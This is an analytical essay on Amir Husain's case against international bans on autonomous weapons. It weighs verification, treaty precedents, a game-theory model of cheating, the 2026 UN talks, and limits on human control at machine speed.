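# Amir Husain's arguments against bans on autonomous weapons

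## Who Amir Husain is and what the proposed bans would forbid

Amir Husain, born in Lahore in 1977, is a Pakistani-American entrepreneur and author who writes about artificial intelligence in war. He opposes an international ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The proposed bans would be binding international prohibitions on some or all such weapons. Husain argues that nobody could enforce a ban, and that countries that obeyed it would grow weaker relative to those that did not. Supporters of a ban include the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies; and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. They expect an arms race if states do nothing, and they point out that states have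 outlawed whole classes of weapons before.

### Husain's career and his commercial interest

Husain moved to Austin, Texas, in 1996 to work in a university computing laboratory and later left a doctoral program to start a company, he told Eng (2019) in *Amir Husain Is Building the Future of A.I.* He started his third company, SparkCognition, in 2013. It became known for industrial software, such as programs that predict when a machine will fail, and its investors included Boeing and Verizon. The company had also sold AI to government customers since its founding, according to Washington Technology's *AI firm forms new federal group* (2020).

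In June 2016 John Allen, a retired US Marine general who had commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, joined SparkCognition's board. The company's announcement (SparkCognition, 2016) concerned cyberattacks on infrastructure and did not mention weapons. A year later Allen and Husain published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. The article builds on the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's term for the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Hyperwar is war in which AI shortens that loop so much that people make few of the decisions. The article's original wording, reproduced in the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, is that "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop.

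Husain's first book, *The Sentient Machine* (2017), is a broadly optimistic account of living alongside intelligent machines. In 2018, SparkCognition's press published a collection of essays on hyperwar by Husain, Allen and others. In *The Cybernetic Society* (2025), Husain describes people and machines as parts of shared feedback systems in business, politics and war.

SparkCognition set up a defence subsidiary in 2020. Its board included Allen, Robert Work (a former deputy defence secretary) and Michèle Flournoy (a former defence under-secretary). At the launch, Husain said "We invented AI-powered weapon systems, prototyped a few" and added that the company held patents on many more, Glover (2020) reported in *SparkCognition Unveils New Defense-Focused AI Company*. He ran SparkCognition through 2023, according to UT Austin's *Amir Husain*, and has since moved on to humanoid robots and mesh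 networking. SparkCognition now trades as Avathon.

For about a decade Husain led a firm that sold AI to armed forces, and a ban on developing autonomous weapons could have closed a line of business in which it held patents. This interest does not refute his arguments. Whether inspectors can tell a forbidden program from a permitted one, for example, does not depend on who raises the problem. The interest matters more where a reader has to take Husain's word. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021), he supports the prediction that AI will beat human pilots partly with SparkCognition's own work on aborted take-offs and on air defence by several aircraft at once. He reports that the AI did "amazingly well" in the air-defence scenarios but gives no figures. This evidence deserves less weight than a test run by outsiders.

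### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Pentagon's 2012 policy on these weapons defines them in nearly the same way, as weapons that "once activated" can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In military usage, a weapon has a person *in the loop* if someone must approve each attack, which means it is not autonomous. A weapon with a person *on the loop* is autonomous, however closely that person supervises it, because it will attack unless they stop it.

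The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an autonomous armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

The second exclusion is easy to forget when reading Husain's 2021 article, which has a long list of foreign drone programmes under a heading that says the future is autonomous. Several entries concern the Turkish TB2, which Azerbaijan used against Armenian armour and air defences in 2020. Yet Husain describes the TB2 as controlled by pilots hundreds of miles away, and no proposed ban on autonomous weapons would forbid a drone flown that way. The TB2's spread is good evidence that cheap unmanned aircraft proliferate, but only indirect evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

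### What each proposal would forbid

In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before they existed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013 (Human Rights Watch, 2015) and demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" (reprinted in Robohub, 2013). Treaty and national law would forbid anyone to develop, produce or use the weapons. This is the most sweeping of the proposals because it covers development, so a state could break the treaty through laboratory work years before it fielded a weapon.

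The Campaign also asks for *meaningful human control*, which means that people must retain enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Human Rights Watch (2018) told a UN meeting that the Campaign saw this requirement and the prohibition as "two sides of the same coin", provided that the control was truly meaningful. So the reach of the ban depends on how much control counts as meaningful. An operator with two seconds to veto an attack is technically on the loop, but few ban advocates would accept that as meaningful control.

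The 2015 letter, which Walsh released at an AI conference that July, is narrower. More than 34,000 people have signed it. The signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would not cover defensive systems or offensive ones under meaningful human control. The letter contains no definition of "offensive" or "meaningful human control". This is a weakness in a text meant to inspire a treaty, since armies routinely use the same missile for attack and defence.

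The letter's signatories argued that autonomous weapons would spread because they need no rare or costly materials. Once one major power built them, the rest would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. Husain also expects them to be cheap and widespread, but he sees this as a reason to build them sooner. The signatories cited as precedents the agreements on chemical and biological weapons, on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers. They also had a stated professional interest, because weapons work could cause a public backlash against AI and deprive the field of its future benefits.

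In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and the Campaign now seeks a treaty that would do much the same. The ban would cover weapons that target people and weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. For all others, states would limit the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the places where forces may use them. They would also require that people can supervise the weapons and switch them off.

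The proposals agree on some weapons and differ on others. All of them would forbid a quadcopter that hunts through a town for men carrying rifles. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is defensive, so the 2015 wording does not cover it, and a two-part treaty would most likely allow it under rules. Under the Campaign's original demand, its legality would depend on whether the sailor at the console has meaningful control. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. If it hunts only radar sets and nobody controls the attack, the 2015 wording would ban it as an offensive weapon, but a two-part treaty could permit it with limits on where and for how long it may fly.

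Husain's best-known objection is to a "blanket" ban, and only the Campaign's original demand comes close to being one. The objection does not necessarily apply to a treaty that leaves most autonomous weapons legal. It might still, because a legal drone that attacks tanks and a banned drone that attacks people could differ only in their software.

### The founders' letter of August 2017

Husain's name entered the public argument over a ban in a complicated way. A group of government experts was due to hold its first meeting on autonomous weapons on 21 August 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with protocols on mines and blinding lasers. The UN cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) named Brazil in particular. Walsh had a second open letter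 ready for that date, this one from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. By 25 August, 126 founders had signed, according to the Campaign's article *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*.

In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the founders wrote that lethal autonomous weapons threatened to become "the third revolution in warfare" and would let wars run faster than people can comprehend. They did not use the word "ban" in the letter, but asked the treaty's members to work hard at preventing an arms race and, in the closing line, to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

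A call for a ban appears in nearly everything published around the letter. The press release said that the group wanted "a ban on their use internationally". Morris (2017) noted the contrast with the letter in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, though that headline also went further than the letter did. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, Conn's *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017), likewise presented the letter as a call on the UN to ban the weapons. Some signatories certainly wanted a ban; Russell called for a treaty in his own statement. But Simonite (2017), in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, called the headlines about a ban misleading, and he was right about the letter's wording.

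Three days after the release, the defence reporter Sandra Erwin published an article that The National Interest reprinted as *'Terminator' Robots* (2017). Erwin wrote that Husain had signed the letter but opposed any ban or restriction that would stifle progress. In a statement to Erwin, Husain described Walsh's initiative as a way to draw attention to the dangers of having no international debate, and said that the industry wanted such a debate. But he called a blanket ban "unworkable and unenforceable". Wendy Anderson, who managed SparkCognition's defence business, added that other countries would carry on, and that a ban or even tight restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage.

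Erwin's report that Amir Husain signed the letter is best treated as a single reporter's claim, because the signatory lists do not confirm it. A copy in the Dutch government's archive, probably the original version, lists no one named Husain and does not mention SparkCognition. The longer list posted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) includes "Zaib Husain, founder & CEO of SparkCognition", while the Future of Life Institute (2017) lists her as founder and CEO of Makerarm. Zaib is Amir Husain's wife, and UT Austin's *The Hearts and Minds Behind AI* confirms that she founded Makerarm, a maker of desktop fabrication machines, in 2015. She may have signed for her own company and someone attached her husband's firm to her name, or he may have signed and someone entered her name instead of his. Erwin's article does not quote him saying that he signed, and no public explanation of the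 mismatch has surfaced.

Whether Husain signed matters little. If he did, he was asking for protection and debate, which is consistent with believing that a ban can't be enforced. The press release makes it look as though he signed a call for a ban and then attacked it.

### His alternative, and what divides the two sides

Husain told Erwin that the alternative to a ban was to "redouble our investment" in AI that is safe, transparent and explainable, meaning that people can find out why a system did what it did. In an interview the same month for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he said that both manned and unmanned systems must comply with the existing laws of war and that courts should punish anyone who fields a system that breaks them. He warned against reducing human control too far too soon, as well as against keeping too much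 of it.

The main attraction of this programme is that a country can adopt it without waiting for Russia or China. But making American software safer does not make other countries' software safer, and the programme depends on research that may not succeed. In Erwin's article, Andy Ilachinski, a scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses, said of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, that "you can't reverse engineer why a certain behavior occurred". The programme is compatible with a treaty, since a government could pay for explainable AI and sign a prohibition in the same year.

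Husain is not known to have replied to the 2015 letter or to the Campaign by name. His 2021 article mentions only unnamed people who believe that fully autonomous systems "should (and more amusingly, could) be banned", and he answers them in a few lines, arguing that AI is a science and cannot be monitored like a nuclear weapon. He therefore objects to bans in general, and readers have to work out how well his objection fits each proposal. Human Rights Watch replied to the sceptics of 2017 that none of them was making a serious case for the unchecked development of weapons without meaningful human control. Husain was not making that case, since he wanted the existing laws of war to bind such weapons and violators to be punished under international law, but he wanted no new prohibition.

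Husain argues that autonomous weapons are coming whatever diplomats agree, and that democracies should build them first and build them well. Ban advocates answer that the outcome is still open and that a common prohibition would leave every country safer than an arms race. They disagree on three questions. The first is whether a ban could be verified, meaning that each party could check that the others were keeping it, and whether rivals would obey it. The second is whether people can keep control of weapons that act at machine speed, especially in a swarm, where many drones or vessels coordinate without a separate operator for each. The third is how these weapons would affect deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose too much. Husain expects autonomous weapons to change what it takes to deter an enemy, while the 2015 signatories feared that armies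 with fewer soldiers at risk would go to war more readily.

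## Whether a ban could be verified and whether rivals would obey it

Husain has published only a few lines on verification. In *A Great Change is Coming* (Defense One, 2020), he wrote that people mistake AI for a product or a feature when it is "a science, much like physics or mathematics". He used the phrase again in his 2021 article, this time to argue that AI is harder to detect, monitor or ban than a nuclear weapon.

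The comparison with physics proves less than Husain suggests. Governments outlawed chemical weapons without stopping anyone from studying chemistry, and ban advocates want to prohibit certain weapons, not AI. But he has a serious point about what an inspector could see.

### Two drones that differ only in software

An inspector who took apart two small attack drones from the same production line, one remotely piloted and one autonomous, could find the same airframe, camera, radio, onboard computer and warhead in both. The remotely piloted drone sends its camera picture to a pilot, who marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's software steers towards it. In the autonomous drone, an image-recognition program marks the vehicle and passes its position to the same steering software. None of the proposed bans would cover the remotely piloted drone. The autonomous one would be an offensive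 weapon if an army sent it out to look for targets.

Inspectors could read a drone's software to check whether it can attack without a person's approval, but few armies would let them, because an enemy could learn from the code how to jam or fool the drone. The owner could also load a different program soon after the inspectors left. A treaty could not simply forbid image recognition on armed drones, because it has legitimate uses on remotely piloted ones. It can point out possible targets to the pilot, or keep tracking a target the pilot has already chosen when jamming cuts the radio link. The only difference between a permitted drone and a banned one may be whether the program waits for a person's approval, which can be a single setting.

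Husain's own writing supports the same conclusion, although he does not explain the mechanism. He describes autonomy as a set of "LEGO bricks" that engineers can add to existing machines, and his favourite example is the Chinese J-6, a fighter from the 1950s. He and Allen wrote in 2018 in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* that China had spent years turning J-6s and the slightly newer J-7s into drones. Cold War treaties limited missiles and bombers largely by counting them, but a count of J-6s would not show which ones could choose a target.

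Even so, Husain makes the contrast with nuclear weapons too sharp. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. Allen and Husain themselves wrote in their 2018 article that US intelligence had badly misjudged how long North Korea would need to build nuclear weapons and long-range missiles.

The software problem makes a ban on development, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots originally demanded, almost impossible to verify, because a laboratory can write and test targeting software without building anything unusual. A ban on use would be easier to verify because using the weapons leaves more evidence. A drone with no radio receiver cannot have had a pilot during its attack. If an army sends out five hundred drones at once but has only thirty trained operators, other governments can reasonably ask who approved the strikes. Wreckage may still hold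 the software, and engineers sometimes reveal what they worked on. This evidence would not amount to routine inspection, but it would give a cheating government some reason to worry about being caught.

### Keeping a record of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann tried to get round the software problem. They asked how a state might prove, after an attack, that a person had ordered it, rather than how to prove that a weapon could not act alone.

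Under their scheme, the state would store the video and other data the operator saw, together with the operator's command to attack. It would run the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one frame would produce a different string. The state would give the string to the treaty's inspectors and keep the file secret. If another country later complained about the attack, the inspectors could ask for the file, run the same calculation and check whether the two strings matched. The state would have to reveal its secrets only for the disputed attack.

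A matching string shows that nobody has altered the file since the state lodged it, but a determined government could have had its software generate a false approval in the first place. The forgery would carry some risk, because it would have to agree with whatever witnesses, satellites and wreckage revealed about the attack. A bigger gap is that a state could keep no record of an attack it meant to deny. The scheme therefore works best for a government that wants to prove its innocence, and it cannot reveal a stockpile of unused autonomous weapons.

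Husain has reason to like this idea, because the courts he wants to enforce the laws of war would need to know what a system had detected and who had ordered the attack. His alternative to a ban depends on much the same evidence as verifying a ban would, although a prosecutor could at least start from a known atrocity and work backwards.

### Rivals and insurgents

Husain's other argument would apply even if inspectors could verify a ban perfectly. He thinks autonomy gives too large a military advantage for governments to give up, and that America's rivals are already working on it. In 2018 he and Allen predicted that rival powers, criminals and even some well-equipped individuals would not "sit on the sidelines for long". His 2021 list of foreign programmes includes Russian helicopters that launch drones, Iranian speedboats that carry them, and Soviet-era biplanes that Azerbaijan converted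 to find and destroy air defences.

The list is weak evidence of whether those countries would break a treaty on autonomous weapons, because no such treaty existed and many of the entries were not autonomous. As late as November 2026, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

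North Korea is better evidence that a determined government can defy a prohibition. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Allen and Husain cite the country to argue that dictators have learned to see nuclear weapons as "the ultimate insurance". They do not apply the case to a ban on autonomous weapons, but it fits Husain's view. Inspectors had found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations by 1992, so the treaty failed there mainly because no penalty was enough to change the government's mind. Nearly every other member has stayed without nuclear weapons, so the prohibition was still worth having, although North Korea's defiance left its neighbours with a dangerous problem.

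Insurgents would not sign a treaty. In Iraq, Islamic State fighters turned remote-controlled quadcopters into grenade bombers. In Syria, unknown attackers sent thirteen armed drones against Russia's Hmeymim airbase and the naval base at Tartus, but Russian guns and jamming defeated them. Allen and Husain thought it unlikely that a single swarming program controlled the thirteen drones. They expected later attacks to be harder to stop, because 3D printers, cheap microcontrollers, mobile phones and open flight-control software would let small groups add autonomy themselves.

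That passage also supports the case for a ban. The signatories of the 2015 letter feared that cheap commercial parts would put autonomous weapons within reach of any warlord. But the same parts make a ban hard to enforce, because no government can control the sale of every camera and circuit board. The disagreement is therefore about how much a ban would still achieve if some people evaded it.

A ban would probably achieve little against a group assembling a dozen drones in a garage. It might do more to stop anyone from making thousands of reliable drones that can work together and resist jamming, since that takes factories, testing and money, which mostly belong to states and large companies. If a ban kept arms manufacturers from making the weapons, insurgents would have to build their own, and home-made versions are usually worse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and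 plenty of money when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the attack killed over a dozen people, far fewer than a competent army could have killed with the same agent. Home-made autonomous drones may not fall as far short of military ones, because good software can be copied for free once someone has leaked it.

### What earlier treaties achieved

Toby Walsh answered the enforcement objection in 2015 by saying that a ban can work without perfect verification. One of his regular examples is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol has no inspectors, lasers are common, and a Chinese manufacturer was already offering a blinding weapon for sale that year. Yet no army is known to have made such weapons a regular part of its arsenal.

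The ban on blinding lasers is a good precedent for banning a weapon early, and for banning one use of a technology that has many others. But armies gave up very little, because they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs and had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. If autonomy is as decisive as Husain thinks, governments will be far more tempted to break a ban on it than they were to use blinding lasers.

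Giving up chemical weapons was a larger sacrifice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and a permanent inspectorate that visits military sites and civilian chemical plants. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Like software, many ingredients of nerve gas also have peaceful uses. The convention has had serious failures too. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators later blamed its air force for further attacks with chlorine and sarin, and the Syrian government survived for years afterwards. A ban on software would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can sample chemicals and weigh what is destroyed, but nobody can show that every copy of a program is gone.

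The 1997 landmine treaty shows what happens when major military powers stay out of a ban. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join. The stigma against mines still had some influence on outsiders, since the United States laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the two decades after the treaty opened. Russia, however, used them heavily in Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after obeying it for years. They wanted the option of mining their borders against Russia, a hostile neighbour that had never joined. Their withdrawal is the best recent evidence for Husain's claim that a ban puts the countries that obey it at a disadvantage.

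Biological weapons are the closest match to the software problem, because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which has no inspectorate, and then secretly expanded its programme. But the same history also supports an argument against Husain. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, after the biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to officials that a nuclear superpower gained little by developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction for poorer countries to copy. Husain expects autonomous weapons to let small countries and insurgents challenge large armies. If he is right, the United States might have more to lose than most countries from making them common.

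Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, wrote in 2015 that the proposed ban was as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War would have been. Walsh, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that they were proposing a treaty, not unilateral disarmament, and that treaties had limited nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. Their reply also addresses the simplest version of Husain's argument, in which America stops and everyone else carries on, but not the possibility that a rival signs the treaty and then cheats.

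### When cheating pays

An example from game theory shows how much detection a treaty would need. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Husain or the ban advocates. Two countries each decide whether to build autonomous weapons, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country abstains | 3 | 0 |
| Country builds | 4 | 1 |

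The country gains a point by building whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation Husain describes.

Under a treaty, other countries might detect a cheater and punish it through sanctions or lost allies. If the probability of detection is *p* and the penalty is *c* points, cheating against a rival that abstains is worth 4 − *pc* on average, compared with 3 for abstaining. Cheating is therefore the worse choice once *pc* exceeds 1. If the chance of detection is 50%, any penalty above 2 is enough. If software is so easy to hide that the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is more than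 double the best score in the table.

Walsh is right that verification can be imperfect, as long as the punishment is heavy enough to make up for it. Husain's point about software amounts to a claim that violators are unlikely to be caught. Syria and North Korea suggest that punishment can also do little harm, at least to a government that is already isolated.

Compliance also depends on trust, because other countries would probably not punish a government for building these weapons after its rival had done so. Let *q* be one country's estimate of the probability that its rival will abstain. Abstaining is then worth 3*q* on average, and building is worth *q*(4 − *pc*) + (1 − *q*). Abstaining is better only if *qpc* exceeds 1. If *pc* is 2, each country must think the other is more likely than not to comply. Two governments that would each honour the treaty if they trusted the other might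 therefore still build the weapons.

The example leaves out insurgents, false accusations and any third country that might start building while the first two watch each other. The payoffs are also open to dispute. Husain would put the value of building alone well above 4, and if it were 10, *pc* would have to exceed 7. A government that expected to win an arms race might prefer the race to mutual restraint, in which case better inspection would not persuade it to sign.

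The argument also leaves out how quickly a country could respond to cheating. A country that discovered it could load targeting software onto its own remotely piloted drones, perhaps within months if it had kept up its research. That would shorten the cheater's lead and make cheating less attractive. The same ability would let every member break the treaty with a software update, which would be worrying in a crisis.

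### The UN votes and the Geneva talks of 2026

Governments are still arguing about whether to have a treaty at all, though most say they want rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). A year later the Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* has since reported a further tally, which most likely comes from the Assembly's disarmament committee in autumn 2026.

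States could support these resolutions without supporting a ban. The 2025 draft asked members of the CCW, the UN convention that hosts the talks, to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. On those figures, some thirty governments supported the resolution without backing binding rules.

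At the CCW talks in September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Inspectors would need an agreed definition before they could check whether countries were obeying a ban. In November the members met in Geneva for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

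The CCW works by consensus, so any country can stop a decision. Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the week in informal talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and optional parts.

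On 21 November, negotiators announced that they would "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that states had not agreed to "negotiate" one and that Russia had insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument could be binding or optional, and any member can still veto it.

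Husain predicted that the major powers would not stop building autonomous weapons, and so far they have not. But he describes the problem as rivals ignoring a ban that America obeys, and in Geneva the United States was among the countries resisting binding rules, which is one reason no treaty exists. The refusals also cast some doubt on the idea that a ban would be meaningless. A government that expected to cheat easily and without consequences could sign, be praised for it and keep building the weapons. Russia spent a week keeping the word "prohibitions" out of a non-binding document. Perhaps it mainly wanted to get back at the European Union, but it may also expect a legal prohibition to put it at some disadvantage.

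Supporters of a treaty could write one among themselves outside the CCW, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could veto such a treaty. Rauf expects the decision to take this route to depend on what the CCW talks produce by 2028. The first members would probably be the countries least likely to build these weapons. Any member with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty would face the same decision that Finland and Poland faced over mines.

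## Whether people can control weapons that act at machine speed

A treaty that permitted some autonomous weapons would need rules on how much control people must have over them. Husain doubts that people can keep much control over a war between machines, a view he bases on his idea of hyperwar.

### How AI shortens the OODA loop

Suppose enemy tanks are approaching a bridge. Analysts spot the vehicles in drone footage (observe), then work out whose they are and where they are heading (orient). A commander chooses a unit to attack them (decide), and that unit receives the order and fires (act). AI can shorten all four steps. Software can scan every drone's footage at once, compare the vehicles with other intelligence, rank the available weapons and send each one a target. Some of this already happens. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, AI cut the time needed to get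 threat warnings to American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to a US general cited in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026).

As the software gets faster, human approval becomes the main source of delay. If the software needs one second to make a choice and a person needs thirty to approve it, the person accounts for about 97% of the cycle. An army that wants to go faster can then cut little except the approval, and cutting it takes the army into hyperwar. In a 2017 interview with Fifth Domain, Husain spoke of shrinking the cycle "to nothingness", which would make it almost impossible to keep people in the loop in most places. He put it a little more mildly in a 2021 article for NDU Press, writing that hyperwar would "eventually" minimise human control over "most decisions".

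Speed matters to Husain and Allen because it could let a small force defeat a much larger one. In their 2018 book *Hyperwar*, they argue that an attacker needs to be stronger than the enemy only at the place and time of the attack. A staff has to find that place by estimating how quickly the enemy could send reinforcements, then give every unit a target and a route. Software could gather hundreds of drones, strike, and scatter them before the enemy's staff had decided where to send help. A small force could win by doing this repeatedly.

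The commander would still supply what soldiers call intent, the purpose of an operation, such as holding a bridge until Friday. Machines would make the plan, carry it out and change it when something went wrong, taking thousands of decisions without human approval. Allen and Husain's *AI Will Change War* (2021), a summary of a talk to a US military audience, warns that a country slow to adopt such systems would decide and adapt more slowly than its opponent, be surprised more often and hit its targets less accurately. The loss of accuracy would follow only if the machines were better at recognising targets as well as faster.

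Husain and Allen think machines would decide better partly because software does not get tired. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who ruled differently when low on glucose. The underlying study looked at parole hearings, and critics later noted that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come up just before the meal breaks. This makes the study weak evidence, although few people would deny that exhausted officers make mistakes.

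A more serious objection concerns orientation, the second step of the loop, in which people use their experience to make sense of what they see. Boyd put great weight on this step. In a 2022 article on automating the OODA loop, James Johnson uses this emphasis to criticise the idea that machine learning can take over command decisions in new and uncertain situations. If a computer's records list a school as a naval base, speeding up the other three steps only makes the attack on the school happen sooner.

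### Where Husain would keep people in charge

Husain told Fifth Domain that the choice to start a war rests with people. He also expected that pulling the trigger might require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict or in peacetime, while reconnaissance became more automatic. He said that giving up too much control too soon would endanger transparency and safety, but that an army that kept too much would be vulnerable to a faster enemy.

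These limits are loosest in the most dangerous wars. A patrol hunting insurgents would keep a person at the trigger, while two major powers with thousands of missiles might not. Husain's reason is that only a capable enemy can exploit a few seconds' delay. But he offers no test of how much control is too little, so a government could accept all his limits and still automate almost any attack once a war had begun.

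He also argued in the interview that autonomous weapons could be more careful than soldiers. A drone can take risks to confirm its target because its loss kills nobody on its own side. A swarm could identify one terrorist commander and attack with only enough explosive to kill that person. But any unmanned weapon, including a remotely piloted drone, can wait to confirm its target for the same reason. Waiting also gives up some of the speed that was supposed to justify making the weapon autonomous.

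An example in *The Sentient Machine* is hard to reconcile with Husain's limits. As the blogger Adrian Quional recounts it in *Book Review*, a North Korean submarine carrying a nuclear-armed ballistic missile approaches US territory. Husain argues that it could be better to let a swarm of autonomous undersea vehicles decide what to do than to keep a person in the loop, because a human decision might take too long to pass through the chain of command.

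The difficulty of communicating underwater is a better argument for autonomy here than speed. Seawater blocks most radio signals and sound carries little data over long distances, so a vehicle that found the submarine might have no way to ask for permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wrote in April 2026 that the loss of communications is the strongest operational case for removing people from the loop. It added that this is also when the risk of an unintended attack is highest, because nobody can call the weapon back.

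A submarine takes days to cross the Pacific, though, and a president could use those days to decide what the swarm may do. If the countries are already at war, people can give the swarm a normal order to sink North Korean submarines in a certain area. If they are at peace, sinking the submarine might start a nuclear war, and by Husain's own rule people should make that choice. The undersea vehicles cannot stop a missile once it is in the air.

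The publisher's description of Husain's *The Cybernetic Society* (2025) presents AI as inescapable on the battlefield and, more generally, as humanity's "equal partner" instead of its tool. This goes further than the interview, in which commanders set the machines' purpose. An equal partner can disagree with a commander, so an army would need to know whose decision stands, and the commander would no longer be in control if it were the machine's.

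### A missile thirty kilometres away

Husain's argument is much stronger for missile defence. For example, if a ship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying towards the ship at 1 km per second, the missile will arrive in 30 seconds. If interception takes 12 seconds, that leaves 18 seconds for a decision.

An officer who needs 5 seconds to approve a shot has ample time if there is only one missile. If several missiles arrive together and the officer has to approve each shot in turn, three approvals take 15 seconds and the fourth comes too late. Approving twenty shots would take 100 seconds. The time left for decisions is *d/v* − *t*, where *d* is the missile's distance at detection, *v* its speed and *t* the time interception takes. A missile flying twice as fast would leave only 3 seconds, too few for even one approval.

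The ship could carry more officers, or one officer could approve all twenty shots together but might then fail to notice that one radar contact isn't a missile. The captain could also authorise the defence in advance. The American Security Project explains that the Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from missiles, already has an automatic mode in which it picks targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires, while a person can intervene.

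Suppose the captain switches on automatic fire for one hour, within 30 km of the ship, and only against objects approaching faster than 0.6 km per second. The system would not fire at an airliner, which flies at about 0.25 km per second, or at a cruise missile flying at that speed. Twenty such missiles, detected at 30 km, would take two minutes to arrive. With the same 12 seconds for interception, the crew would have 108 seconds, enough to approve all twenty shots one by one. The ship therefore needs automatic fire only against targets that approach too fast for people to judge.

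The captain has exercised control before the attack by limiting its targets, area and duration. A two-part treaty would require the same kind of limits for autonomous weapons that stayed legal. These limits are stricter than Husain's "intent". A swarm ordered to keep the enemy out of a strait has to determine whether a fishing boat is an enemy, but a ban on firing at slow vessels protects the boat however the swarm classifies it.

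Limits like these work only if the commander can predict what the weapon will do within them. ARI explains that older air defences follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace, whereas newer image-recognition systems learn from examples and can fail without warning on unfamiliar scenes. Maven, a Pentagon program that originally searched drone footage for targets, had learned from pictures of Afghanistan, so it was of little use in Ukraine at the start of Russia's invasion until its training data included satellite images of that country. A drone that searches a town for armed men has the same problem, unlike a system that follows a rule based on a missile's speed.

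ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to defences that must act without delay, so it would exempt the ship in the example. It would mainly restrict weapons sent out to find targets, and an attacker using those can often choose when to begin.

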